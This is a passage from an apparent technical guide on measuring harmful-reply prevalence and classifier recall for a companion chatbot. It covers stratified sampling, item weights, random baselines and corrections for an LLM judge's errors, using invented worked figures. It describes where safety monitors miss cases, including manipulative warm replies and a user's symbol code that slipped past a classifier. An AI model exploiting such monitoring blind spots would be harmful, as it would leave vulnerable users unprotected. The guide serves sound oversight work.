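Neyman allocation needs each stratum's standard deviation, which the operator must guess or estimate from earlier verdicts. Suppose the operator uses the classifier's scores and estimates that only one in a million items in the rest is a true case, when the true rate is one in 2,000. The formula then allocates 325 calls to the rest, and the standard error rises to 0.113 points, higher than under uniform sampling.

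Relying on a small pilot sample can cause the same error. If the operator starts with 167 items from each stratum, there is a 92% chance that it will find no cases in the "rest" stratum. The formula would then use a standard deviation of zero for that stratum and assign it no further calls. In simulations by Morikawa and colleagues, methods that plugged pilot results directly into the formula could be more than ten times worse when the pilots were sparse.

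Their alternative, TS-Neyman, treats each standard deviation as uncertain. Before each call, it draws a plausible standard deviation for every stratum from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then picks the stratum where one more call would reduce the squared standard error most. A stratum with few verdicts sometimes gets a high draw, so the method keeps checking it. The researchers replayed it on news comments divided into five strata by a model's confidence. Its average squared error stayed within about 8% of what would be possible if the standard deviations were known, and was 7–14% lower than with equal numbers of calls per stratum.

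If the pilot finds nothing in the rest, a simpler safeguard is to plan as if it had found one case in the 167. That estimate is 12 times too high and gives the rest about 4,200 calls, but the standard error is still only 0.056 points. Overestimating the risk in the largest stratum raises the standard error much less than underestimating it.

### Pinterest's weights for individual items

Strata treat all their items alike, although an item just below the escalation threshold is probably riskier than one far below it. Pinterest instead gives every piece of content its own weight:

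w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of times people viewed the content that day, and s is its risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Setting both to zero gives nearly uniform sampling. The small constant ε keeps content with a very low score in the draw. Pinterest assigns the day's median score to content that has no score, so that new content isn't left out. The probability p of picking an item in any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

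To estimate prevalence, Dobi and colleagues use the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator:

prevalence = sum of (C × Y / p) ÷ sum of (C / p)

Both sums are over the sampled items, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In a private chat, C is 1 for every reply, so the estimate is the total weight of the sampled violations divided by the total weight of all sampled items.

The operator can draw such a sample as replies arrive, without storing the whole day's traffic. For each item, the program picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the 5,000 items with the smallest results, so items with larger weights are more likely to be selected. The operator can also use this sample to estimate separate rates for different groups, for example each chatbot version or new and long-standing users, though small groups will have wide intervals.

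If the risk scores change, the weights correct for it, so the main effect is on the width of the confidence interval. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it computes the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree within their uncertainty.

### Finding more cases does not guarantee precision

Pinterest's 6- to 11-fold gain in sampled violations helps find cases, but it doesn't by itself show that the estimate is more precise.

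In the companion example, if the scores are accurate probabilities and the operator samples in direct proportion to them (γ = 1), the strata get about 2,985, 1,343 and 672 calls. The judge finds 611 cases, 36 times as many as with uniform sampling, but the standard error is the same, at 0.082 percentage points. The precision gained in the risky strata only offsets the precision lost in the rest.

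Sampling in proportion to the square root of the probability (γ = 0.5) nearly matches the 0.047 points of Neyman allocation. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the general rule that an item's sampling probability is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance.

In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, γ = 1 gave narrower intervals than weighting by views alone. But their simulated scores averaged 0.2 for harmless content and 0.8 for violations, so they varied much less than true probabilities do when only one item in 200 is a violation. This compression has part of the same effect as taking the square root, so an operator should test several values of γ on past verdicts.

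Dobi and colleagues also report an effective sample size, which falls when the weights are very uneven:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

This figure can be misleading when the weights follow risk. The Neyman design's 5,000 calls give an estimate as precise as one from 15,300 uniform calls, but the figure is about 3,670, as if a quarter of the calls had been wasted. The mixed design is as precise as 6,600 uniform calls, but its figure is about 1,100. The figure is a useful warning about heavy weights, but the operator should judge precision by the confidence interval.

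### Using the cheap score as a prediction

So far the classifier's score has only guided the sampling. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use a cheap model's predictions in the estimate itself. They average the following quantity over all items, including those the expensive labeller never sees:

f + (Y − f) × ξ / π

Here f is the cheap classifier's prediction, Y is the expensive label (the judge's verdict in the companion example), π is the item's inclusion probability, and ξ is 1 if the judge reviews the item and 0 otherwise. Every item contributes its prediction to the estimate, and each reviewed item also contributes the prediction's error, weighted to represent the errors on similar unreviewed items. On average, these corrections cancel any bias in the predictions, so a poor classifier makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

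The noise depends on (Y − f)²/π, which is large when the prediction f is far from the label Y and the inclusion probability π is tiny. The best items to label most often are therefore those where the cheap model is likely to make large errors. In tests on survey, census and protein data, this could reduce the number of labels needed by over 80% compared with random sampling without predictions.

For yes-or-no questions, Zrnic and Candès sample in proportion to uncertainty, which they measure as twice the predicted probability of the less likely answer, so it is highest at 50%. This works less well for rare behaviour. Every stratum in the companion example has a rate below 50%, so the method would sample in direct proportion to risk and give the same 0.082 points as uniform sampling. Using the square root, as in their formula for the ideal rule, works better here.

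Using the score as a prediction may add little once the operator has good strata. If the prediction f is just the stratum's average rate, the best sampling rule is again Neyman allocation, and any further gain must come from score differences within strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured that gain on three sets of human preference data and 19 question-answering systems. After they divided answers into ten groups by score, the best fixed correction reduced average squared error by only another 1.00–5.27% in the main tests.

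Liu and colleagues recommend starting with score strata, giving each stratum judge calls in proportion to its size, and adding complications only when they prove useful. In the companion example, this would give a standard error of 0.077 points, barely better than uniform sampling. Most outcomes in the study were far more common than one in 300, so their standard deviations differed less between strata. The companion operator's differ 18-fold, so it has much more to gain from unequal sampling. But Liu and colleagues also found that unequal sampling can increase error when human judgments vary among items with confident scores, as with warm, manipulative replies that score low.

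### Blending risk-based and uniform sampling

Mixing in uniform sampling protects against overconfident scores. Zrnic and Candès propose a weighted average of the two rules, and by default they give uniform sampling half the weight when labels arrive one at a time. For the companion operator, weighting risk-based and uniform sampling equally would give the strata about 1,518, 897 and 2,586 calls. This split would find 314 cases with a standard error of 0.051 points, a good compromise between the Neyman and mixed designs.

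Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the blend from data. They label an initial batch and use it to estimate how large the cheap model's errors are for different kinds of item. Because these estimates may be wrong, they pick the blend with the lowest worst-case expected variance, allowing the estimates to be off by up to a set margin. The less reliable the estimates are, the closer the method moves to uniform sampling.

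They recommend a geometric blend, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities. With equal exponents, it samples in proportion to the square root of risk, so it again comes close to Neyman allocation in the companion example.

The researchers tested the method on a political survey, census data and three text-labelling tasks, including misinformation in headlines. For the texts, GPT-4o stated its confidence in each label. It was often overconfident, which led to tiny inclusion probabilities and wide intervals under the original active method. The robust version was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling, and sometimes much better than both.

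When Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to their 19 question-answering systems, it beat its own uniform version on 18 but beat plain proportional sampling within score strata on only four. An operator with good strata should therefore expect a robust method to prevent bad results more than to improve good ones.

### When the cheap model also costs money

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, include the price of the cheap model in the calculation. They call it the weak rater and the expensive one the strong rater. If the strong rater reads a fixed share of items, whatever their content, the best share is:

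√( (weak cost / strong cost) × E / (V − E) )

E is the weak rater's average squared error, and V is the variance of the strong rater's verdicts. If E is close to V or larger, the weak rater's predictions don't help, and the operator should use the strong rater every time.

The companion classifier's yes-or-no flags fail this test. They are wrong for 9,350 items in a million (8,000 false flags and 1,350 missed cases), so E is 0.00935, while V is 0.00334. Predicting that no item is a true case would be more accurate. Using each stratum's rate as the prediction lowers E to 0.00294, which is just low enough to help.

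The gain is larger when the chance of judge review varies by item. The best rule sets that chance in proportion to the square root of the item's expected squared error, up to a limit above which the judge reviews every item. At the example's prices, an outside auditor with $180 a day would score about 31,600 random items for $29 and spend the other $151 on about 4,200 judge calls. The judge would review every flagged item in that batch, 42% of the high-risk items and 9% of the rest. The standard error would be 0.053 points, and matching it with uniformly sampled judge calls would cost more than twice as much. The companion operator already scores all its traffic for moderation, so it can ignore the scoring cost and use Neyman allocation.

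Angelopoulos and colleagues found savings of a similar size on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots' answers. The strong rater was the majority view of ten Gemini evaluations, and the weak one was a small Gemma model trained to predict them. The active method needed about 40% of the strong rater's budget to reach the same accuracy as using the strong rater alone. For that test, the researchers took the settings from comparisons of other chatbots. The savings were smaller when they had to learn the settings from the first 200 items.

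An operator may have several cheap models, such as an activation probe and a small language model. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses, for each item, which cheap models to run and the probability of getting the expensive label, within one budget. Across 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than with ordinary random sampling, compared with about 15% for the best version that used a single cheap model.

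Those budgets exclude the labelled data needed to set up the method, and the proof that its intervals are valid requires every inclusion probability to stay above a fixed minimum. The method may suit an operator better for choosing which items get expensive human gold labels, with the small model and the judge as predictors.

### A recipe with a pilot and a probability floor

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, combine several of these ideas in an algorithm called Threadsafe. They developed it to measure patterns in toxic online comments, such as whether toxicity rises deeper in a thread, using a limited number of human labels. Adapted to the companion operator's 5,000 judge calls, it works like this:

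1. Spend 10% of the budget, 500 calls, on a pilot spread across the strata.
2. Fit a simple model that predicts each item's chance of being a true case from its score and other signals. Pull predictions towards 50% where the model has little data, so that it can't neglect items it is wrongly sure about.
3. Divide the remaining items at random into four pools and spend 1,125 calls on each in turn.
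4. In each pool, draw at least 10% of the calls uniformly. Draw the others in proportion to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the model's prediction.
5. Record each item's inclusion probability before the judge reads it, and refit the model after each pool.

The uniform share in step 4 gives every item a minimum probability of being sampled. With a 10% share, each item keeps at least a tenth of its chance under uniform sampling, so no sampled item in the example has a weight (the number of items it represents) above about 2,000. The squared standard error is at most about ten times that of a uniform sample, however bad the model is. The 1,000 baseline items in the mixed design provide the same kind of minimum with a 20% share, which limits the weight to 1,000 and the squared standard error to five times the uniform figure.

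Yue and Vance tested the algorithm in simulated audits of seven sets of online comments and chatbot dialogues that people had already labelled. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 94.9% of the time. They were 25% narrower than those of a method that used the same predictions with uniform sampling, and 19% narrower than those from active inference. Using one wave instead of four made the intervals 30% wider with 250 labels but 5% wider with 8,000. Leaving out the adjustment in step 2 barely changed the average width, but worst-case coverage fell from about 92% to 86%.

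True cases were much more common in those datasets than in the companion example, making up 7.6% of the news comments and at least 10.9% of each of the other collections. At a rate of one case in 300, a 500-call pilot will probably reveal little about the rest, so the operator may want a floor above 10%.

A service that samples every day can simplify the procedure by treating each day as a wave. It uses yesterday's verdicts to set today's inclusion probabilities, and only today's verdicts to compute today's estimate. This avoids a problem Liu and colleagues found when they used pilot results to determine the later sampling and also included the pilot labels in the final estimate. On the question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

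### How large the random baseline should be

The operator can choose the baseline's size by deciding on the smallest change it must detect and how soon. Suppose it compares two periods of D days each, with b baseline items a day. It wants an 80% chance of noticing a relative change r in prevalence p, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The change then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the periods, which gives:

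b = 15.7 / (p × r² × D)

Halving the change to detect requires four times as many items. The table applies the formula to the example's prevalence of 0.335%.

| Rise to detect (invented figures) | Baseline items per day, comparing weeks | Baseline items per day, comparing four-week periods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence doubles | 670 | 170 |
| Prevalence rises by half | 2,700 | 670 |
| Prevalence rises by a quarter | 10,700 | 2,700 |

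A random baseline of 1,000 items a day, one fifth of the budget, can therefore detect a rise of about 82% from one week to the next, or 41% from one four-week period to the next. The operator would need more than twice its whole budget to detect a 25% rise from one week to the next.

The pooled estimate does better because it also uses the flagged and high-risk samples. Dobi and colleagues derive a planning rule for the smallest relative change that can be detected between two weeks. This change is about 0.76 times half the width of the daily 95% confidence interval, divided by prevalence. The rule, which Pinterest also uses to set its alerts, gives 32% for the mixed design and 21% for Neyman allocation. Dobi and colleagues treat these figures as a best case because daily errors may be correlated.

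An operator that trusts its strata can plan with the pooled figure. An operator that wants a check independent of its classifier should use the formula for b to set the size of the random baseline, then allocate the remaining judge calls by risk.

Either way, a change confined to the rest of the traffic is much harder to detect. With 900 calls a day there, daily cases would have to rise from 450 to about 1,450 before a comparison of two weeks would reliably show the change. Detecting a doubling in the same time would take about 4,500 calls a day in the rest, or a random baseline that used almost the entire budget.

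## Using the random baseline to find what the classifier misses

In the mixed design, the random baseline includes about 900 items a day from the rest of the traffic. Reviewing these items gives the operator its only evidence about the 450 daily cases that score low and match none of the high-risk rules, even though the judge finds a true case among them only roughly every other day. Among flagged items, it confirms about 500 cases a day.

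### Why reviewing flags cannot measure recall

Reviewing flagged items can show the classifier's precision but not its recall, because it never reveals how many true cases went unflagged.

Precision and recall can differ widely. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), people labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled six of the 27 and none of the safe posts, so its precision was 100% and its recall 22%. With so few unsafe posts, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 11% to 41%. The service caught six of the ten unsafe posts with the kinds of harm it labels automatically, but none of those that depended on human moderators, who mostly see posts that users have reported.

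Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Doctors tend to order the definitive test for patients whose first test was positive, so they rarely learn which negative results were wrong. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases them.

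The mixed design would produce the same bias if the operator forgot to apply the weights. The judge finds about 518 cases a day, of which 502 are flagged, so the unweighted estimate of recall would be 97%, while the true recall is 60%.

User complaints can't fill the gap, but they do set a limit. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, treat each confirmed report about an item the system had passed as a known miss. Recall can then be no higher than:

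T / (T + C)

Recall is at most T/(T + C), where T is the number of correct flags and C is the number of confirmed misses. If the companion operator confirmed 50 complaints a day about unflagged replies (an invented figure), recall could be at most 2,000/2,050, or 98%. This limit holds however few people complain, but when users like the replies that harm them, they rarely complain, and the limit is far too high to be useful.

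Retraining can make the problem worse if the operator trains a new classifier on the judge's verdicts and treats every unreviewed item as harmless. The 1,350 true cases a day below the threshold then become examples of acceptable replies, so the classifier learns to treat warm, isolating advice as safe. Suppose the new version drops 4,000 of the 8,000 daily false flags but also loses 200 of the 2,000 correct ones. Precision rises from 20% to 31% while recall falls from 60% to 54%, and an operator that looks only at flags will see only the improvement.

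Leaving unreviewed items out of the training data avoids those false labels, but the old blind spots remain.

### Estimating the missed cases

To estimate recall, the operator draws unflagged items at random within each stratum and mixes them with the flagged ones. The operator hides the first-tier score, the stratum and the reason for selection from both the judge and the people who check its verdicts. This information could bias them toward finding violations in flagged items and overlooking violations in unflagged ones.

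The operator then multiplies each stratum's rate of true cases by its size:

recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃)

N is the number of items in a stratum and p the share that the judge finds to be true cases. Stratum 1 holds the flagged items, so the other two terms in the denominator are the missed cases. The table shows what 30 days of the mixed design would produce on average, still assuming a perfect judge.

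| Stratum (invented figures) | Items read in 30 days | Cases found | Estimated cases per day | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 75,300 | 15,060 | 2,000 | 13 |
| Unflagged, high-risk | 47,700 | 477 | 900 | 41 |
| Rest | 27,000 | 13.5 | 450 | 122 |

Each case found in the rest represents about 33 missed cases a day (900,000 divided by 27,000). The count of 13.5 typically varies by its square root, about 3.7, so the standard error is 3.7 times 33, or 122.

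Together, the two unflagged strata hold an estimated 1,350 missed cases a day, with a standard error of about 129. The 95% interval for recall is therefore about 55% to 65%. Nine tenths of the squared error in the number of missed cases comes from the rest, so reviewing more flagged items would barely narrow the interval. Neyman allocation, which samples 3,041 items a day from the rest, would narrow it to between 57% and 63%.

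The 1,000 daily baseline items give a simpler estimate that needs no weights. In a month they contain about 100 true cases, of which the classifier flagged 60. The estimated recall is again 60%, but the interval is wider, from 50% to 69%.

Shorter periods give much less precise estimates. In a week, the operator would expect about three cases from the rest, and a count of three is compatible with anything from 90 to 1,250 missed cases a day in that stratum.

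Weighting matters whichever group the sample over-represents. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) tested a rule for choosing which papers to include in a literature review. The rule had accepted 1,870 records and rejected 840. Rezaee sampled 120 from each group, and an independent rater judged them without knowing the rule's decisions. In the sample, the rule had accepted 87.2% of the eligible records. But rejected records made up half of the sample and less than a third of the pool, so the raw figure exaggerated the losses. After reweighting, recall was 93.8%, with an estimated 77 eligible records wrongly rejected. The companion operator's sample has the opposite imbalance, so its raw figure is too high.

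Another common mistake is to report the share of unflagged items that are true cases as if it were the share of true cases missed. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their owners. People checked 361 posts that the model had cleared and found six disclosures, which the study reports as a false negative rate of 1.7%. A false negative rate is normally a share of all true cases, but this one is a share of the cleared posts that people checked. At that rate, the full set of 34,987 cleared posts would contain about 580 missed disclosures. Whether that is a small loss depends on how many disclosures the model found. In the companion example, 0.14% of unflagged items are true cases, yet the classifier misses 40% of all true cases.

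Even a small sample can reveal a serious recall problem if misses are common. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 1.5 million user messages for hostility or pressure directed at chatbots. At least one of their two detectors flagged 5% of the messages. Among 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, they found four missed cases (13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%). If those 29 are typical of unflagged messages, even the low end of that interval implies more missed cases than flagged messages, so recall would be below half even if every flag were correct.

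### What it means to find no misses

When a random sample of n items contains no true cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, by the rule of three. This is because the chance of drawing no cases at a true rate of p is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

If a day's sample of 900 items from the rest contains no cases, the rate there is probably below 0.33%, which still allows up to 3,000 missed cases a day. If a month's sample of 27,000 items contains none, the bound falls to 100 a day.

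Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Beyond Simulations*. Most of them work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Clinicians reviewed 600 conversations chosen at random from 20,000, without seeing the automated verdicts. Six of the conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.50% on the failure rate across all conversations.

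That bound offers limited reassurance because only 1% of the conversations called for crisis resources. For a user at risk, the relevant figure is how often Ash fails when they need help, and only six conversations measure that. Ash failed in none of the six, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 46%. The study's language-model judge also flagged all six, so its recall is equally uncertain, with an interval from 54.1% to 100%.

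The researchers also give a much lower estimate. Among 800 conversations the judge had flagged, clinicians found three in which Ash gave no crisis resources to a user who mentioned self-harm. Dividing three by the lowest plausible recall for the judge gives about 5.5 failures in 20,000 conversations, whereas the random sample allows for up to 100. The lower figure assumes that the judge is as likely to flag a conversation in which Ash failed as any other conversation about self-harm. If unusual wording caused both models to make errors, there would be more failures than estimated.

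Agarwal and colleagues describe the same danger in content moderation. When the automated system, the second review and the audit all apply the same mistaken reading of the policy, their results agree and the error stays hidden. A random baseline can reveal only the misses that its judge detects, so people should also read some of the baseline items that the judge clears.

### How well Anthropic's screener worked on rated chats

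To check how many cases of disempowerment potential their Claude Haiku 4.5 screener missed, Sharma and colleagues ran both the screener and the full Claude Opus 4.5 ratings on 5,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

The screener excluded 78.4% of all conversations, but only 11.7% of those that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential. Its recall for these conversations was therefore about 88%, measured against Opus's ratings rather than human labels. It excluded a larger share of mild cases, which matters less when a policy covers only serious ones. The screener is designed to exclude conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, so some of the 11.7% may not be mistakes.

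Rated conversations are not typical of ordinary traffic. In the main study, the screener kept 21.6% of the rated sample but only 7.35% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues note that feedback data may overrepresent problematic conversations.

A higher rate of cases would not by itself bias the estimate, because recall is calculated only from true cases. The 88% would also apply to ordinary traffic if serious cases there were as easy to recognise as those in rated chats. But they may be subtler, because people may be more likely to rate long, emotional or striking conversations, which may also be easier to screen. The screener would then miss a larger share of the serious cases in ordinary traffic.

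Rating a random sample of the excluded conversations would show whether the screener performs as well on ordinary traffic. It removed about 1.39 million conversations from the main dataset. If it also missed 11.7% of the serious cases in that dataset, the study's published counts imply that a random sample of 5,000 excluded conversations would contain between 6 and 14 serious cases. Finding 30 would show that recall was much worse on ordinary traffic. Rating these 5,000 would add less than 5% to the 110,233 conversations that Opus rated for the study.

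A companion operator should therefore validate its first tier on a random sample of its own traffic, even if it has thousands of labelled complaints or rated chats. Those collections are useful for finding examples, but recall estimated from them may be too high.

### Hiding rejected items among the accepted ones

In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included a check for misses in their review process and set a rule for when to search again. They wanted to extract the mental-health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 test conversations about health. Claude Opus 4.8 screened the full collection and marked 641 conversations as relevant or borderline.

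Three clinicians then reviewed those 641 in random order, mixed with 150 controls that the model had rejected, without knowing which were which. If a majority of the clinicians included more than 5% of the controls, the team would search the rejected conversations again.

The clinicians included nine of the 150, or 6%. The team used the reviewers' notes on these misses to write a broader set of instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied them to the 4,209 rejected conversations that had not served as controls. The clinicians accepted 14 of the 81 candidates this produced. They also accepted one of 25 new hidden controls, or 4%, so the search stopped with 610 conversations.

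The concealment and the use of reviewers' notes are worth copying, but the second check was too small. If 6% of the rejected conversations were still relevant, a sample of 25 would contain at most one of them about 55% of the time. The search would then stop, even if the second round had achieved nothing.

The search also seems to have missed many relevant conversations. Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that roughly 6% of the excluded pool may still concern mental health by a liberal standard. Six percent of the 4,209 is about 250, and the second round recovered 14. On that estimate, the final collection holds about 72% of the relevant conversations. Some of the missed conversations are probably borderline, since the clinicians agreed with one another much less in the second round.

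A 5% stopping rule would be useless for the companion operator, because true cases make up only 0.05% of the rest. The operator should instead base its rule on recall, for example by starting a new search whenever the lower end of the monthly interval falls below 50%.

### Sorting the misses and acting on them

The operator can't tell from a count of misses what to fix, so a person should read each one and record why the classifier passed it. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues do something similar with widely viewed violations that recur in consecutive daily samples. Policy specialists attribute each one to an unclear part of the policy, a new kind of threat or a labelling error, and each cause has its own remedy. The companion operator could use the categories below.

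| Why the classifier missed it | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Its score was just below the threshold | Mild guilt at a goodbye | Lower the threshold |
| It occurs in a situation the operator can detect | The chatbot gives in after pushback | Add a stratum |
| It is worded unlike the training examples | Warm advice to avoid a sister | Collect new training data |
| The harm depends on earlier turns | A third approval of staying home | Give the classifier more context |
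| Reviewers disagree about it | Strong praise for a risky plan | Clarify the policy |

The fourth type can be especially hard to spot. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in symbols, Ash's safety classifier did not trigger.

The roughly 14 misses found in the rest each month are too few to show how common each type is, but they can suggest what to look for. If three of them state an absent person's motives as fact, the operator can write a rule that finds such replies and run the 300-item trial described earlier. The high-risk stratum supplies about 477 more misses a month, enough to roughly estimate each type's share.

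Lowering the threshold is the easiest remedy but often a poor one. In the earlier breakdown of the high-risk stratum, the 50,000 items scoring just below the threshold contain 150 true cases. Sending all of them to the judge would raise recall from 60% to 64%, at 333 calls, or about $12, per additional case. The 5,000 replies to goodbyes contain 250 cases, which works out to 20 calls, or 72 cents, per case. The operator should use spare calls on these replies first.

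New training data can reduce the classifier's misses without adding daily judge calls. The operator should keep all baseline items out of that data, including the misses, along with other turns from the same conversations. A classifier trained on a missed reply will probably flag it next time, but this shows only that it has learned that reply. Agarwal and colleagues warn that tuning a system against a known audit set can hide its errors, just as a shared blind spot can.

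The operator can instead search other traffic for replies similar to each baseline miss and have the judge label them. The 1,500 high-risk items it draws separately each day also yield about 15 cases, or 450 a month, that are available for training.

Keeping the baseline separate also makes new classifiers cheap to test. One month's baseline contains 30,000 items with verdicts, including about 100 true cases, and rescoring them with a model like gpt-5.6-luna costs about $28. The operator should set each candidate's threshold so that it flags 1% of items, as the current classifier does, because any classifier can raise its recall by flagging more. If the current version catches 60 of the 100 cases and a new one catches 75, the new one is probably better. But if the operator tries 20 versions on the same month, the best result may be partly due to luck, so the operator should test that version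 again on the next month's baseline.

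## Correcting for the judge's own errors

The estimates so far assume that every judge verdict is correct. Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate a real judge is. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless items that it clears. Harmless items that it flags are false positives. Suppose the companion operator's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% (invented figures, like the rest of the example).

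### How a 0.5% error more than doubles the rate

If this judge read all 1,000,000 items in a day, it would catch 3,015 of the 3,350 true cases. It would also wrongly flag 4,983 of the 996,650 harmless items. The operator would measure a prevalence of 0.80% when the true figure is 0.335%, and 62% of the judge's positive verdicts would be wrong. The missed cases lower the estimate by 0.03 percentage points, while the false positives raise it by 0.50.

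| Stratum (invented figures) | True cases | Positive verdicts | False positives | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,840 | 40 | 20% | 18.4% |
| Unflagged, high-risk | 900 | 1,255 | 445 | 1% | 1.4% |
| Rest | 450 | 4,903 | 4,498 | 0.05% | 0.54% |
| All traffic | 3,350 | 7,998 | 4,983 | 0.335% | 0.80% |

Nine tenths of the false positives are among unflagged items, where the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate. Among flagged items, 98% of positive verdicts are right, so an operator that spot-checks only flagged items would think the judge was excellent. The errors also lower the estimate of the first tier's recall. The flagged stratum has 1,840 of the 7,998 positive verdicts, which gives an estimate of 23% when the true recall is 60%.

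Dobi and colleagues give the general relation. If θ is the true prevalence, r the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate (one minus specificity), then:

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all positive verdicts wrong. The judge's positive rate overestimates prevalence when θ is below f/(1 − r + f), which is 4.8% for the companion judge, and underestimates it when θ is above that, as in the flagged stratum.

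Pinterest therefore writes its judge prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level. Suppose a stricter prompt lowered the companion judge's sensitivity to 75% but raised its specificity to 99.9%. The measured rate would be 0.35%, much closer to the true rate, but the judge would miss more than twice as many cases. An operator that also uses verdicts to help users may want a lenient prompt for finding cases and a strict one for measurement.

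### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the operator knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Expanding the relation above gives a measured rate of f + (r − f) × θ, and solving for θ gives:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

For the companion judge this is (0.80% − 0.50%) / (0.90 − 0.005), which recovers 0.335%.

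The correction is imprecise because the operator has to estimate f from items that people have labelled. Among 1,000 items that humans have found harmless, the judge will wrongly mark about five. That count varies by chance, so the estimate of f has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, or two thirds of the prevalence. Dividing by 0.895 raises the standard error of the corrected prevalence to about 0.25 points. If the judge happens to mark three of the 1,000 items, the corrected prevalence is 0.56%. If it marks seven, the result is 0.11%, and if it marks eight or more, which happens about 13% of the time, the result is zero or negative. Reducing the standard error of the corrected prevalence to 0.05 points would take about 25,000 harmless items with human labels.

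*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. The paper simulates a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

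Lee and colleagues also ask whether the human labels would be more useful without the judge. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, with people's votes as the reference. None of the seven produced a corrected estimate with lower variance than a simple average of the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, a small judge model did well enough to lower the variance.

Correcting the companion judge's verdicts also gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. With 1,000 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 0.26 points, compared with 0.18 for the human labels alone. The judge's specificity would have to be about 99.8% for the corrected estimate to be more precise.

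### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge reads every sampled item, humans label a random part of the sample, and the operator subtracts the average gap between the two:

θ = judge's rate on all sampled items − (judge's rate − human rate on the human-labelled part)

In a sample of 1,000 human-labelled items from the companion service, the judge flags 8 on average and the humans flag 3.35. The judge's rate is therefore 0.465 percentage points higher than the humans', and subtracting this gap from the judge's 0.80% again gives 0.335%. The active methods for dividing the judge budget use the same correction, but here the judge is the cheap rater.

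A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

θ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all sampled items − judge's rate on the human-labelled part)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones, and is about 0.38 in the companion example.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, the plain method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned method is as precise as any standard method can be. The table applies the paper's formulas to the companion service, again with 1,000 random human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

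| Method (invented figures) | Standard error of prevalence |
|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0.18 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.26 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.23 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 0.15 points |

The plain method does worse than human labels alone because the judge is wrong on about 5.3 items in 1,000, while only 3.35 in 1,000 are true cases. The tuned method makes 1,000 human labels as useful as about 1,500 would be alone. That gain is optimistic, since the operator would have to estimate λ from a sample with three or four true cases.

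Chen and colleagues found a much larger advantage over Rogan–Gladen because they tested worse judges. They simulated 2,000 items with 20 to 200 human labels, a prevalence between 10% and 90%, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% to 80%. The tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than the plain ones. With the weakest judge, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

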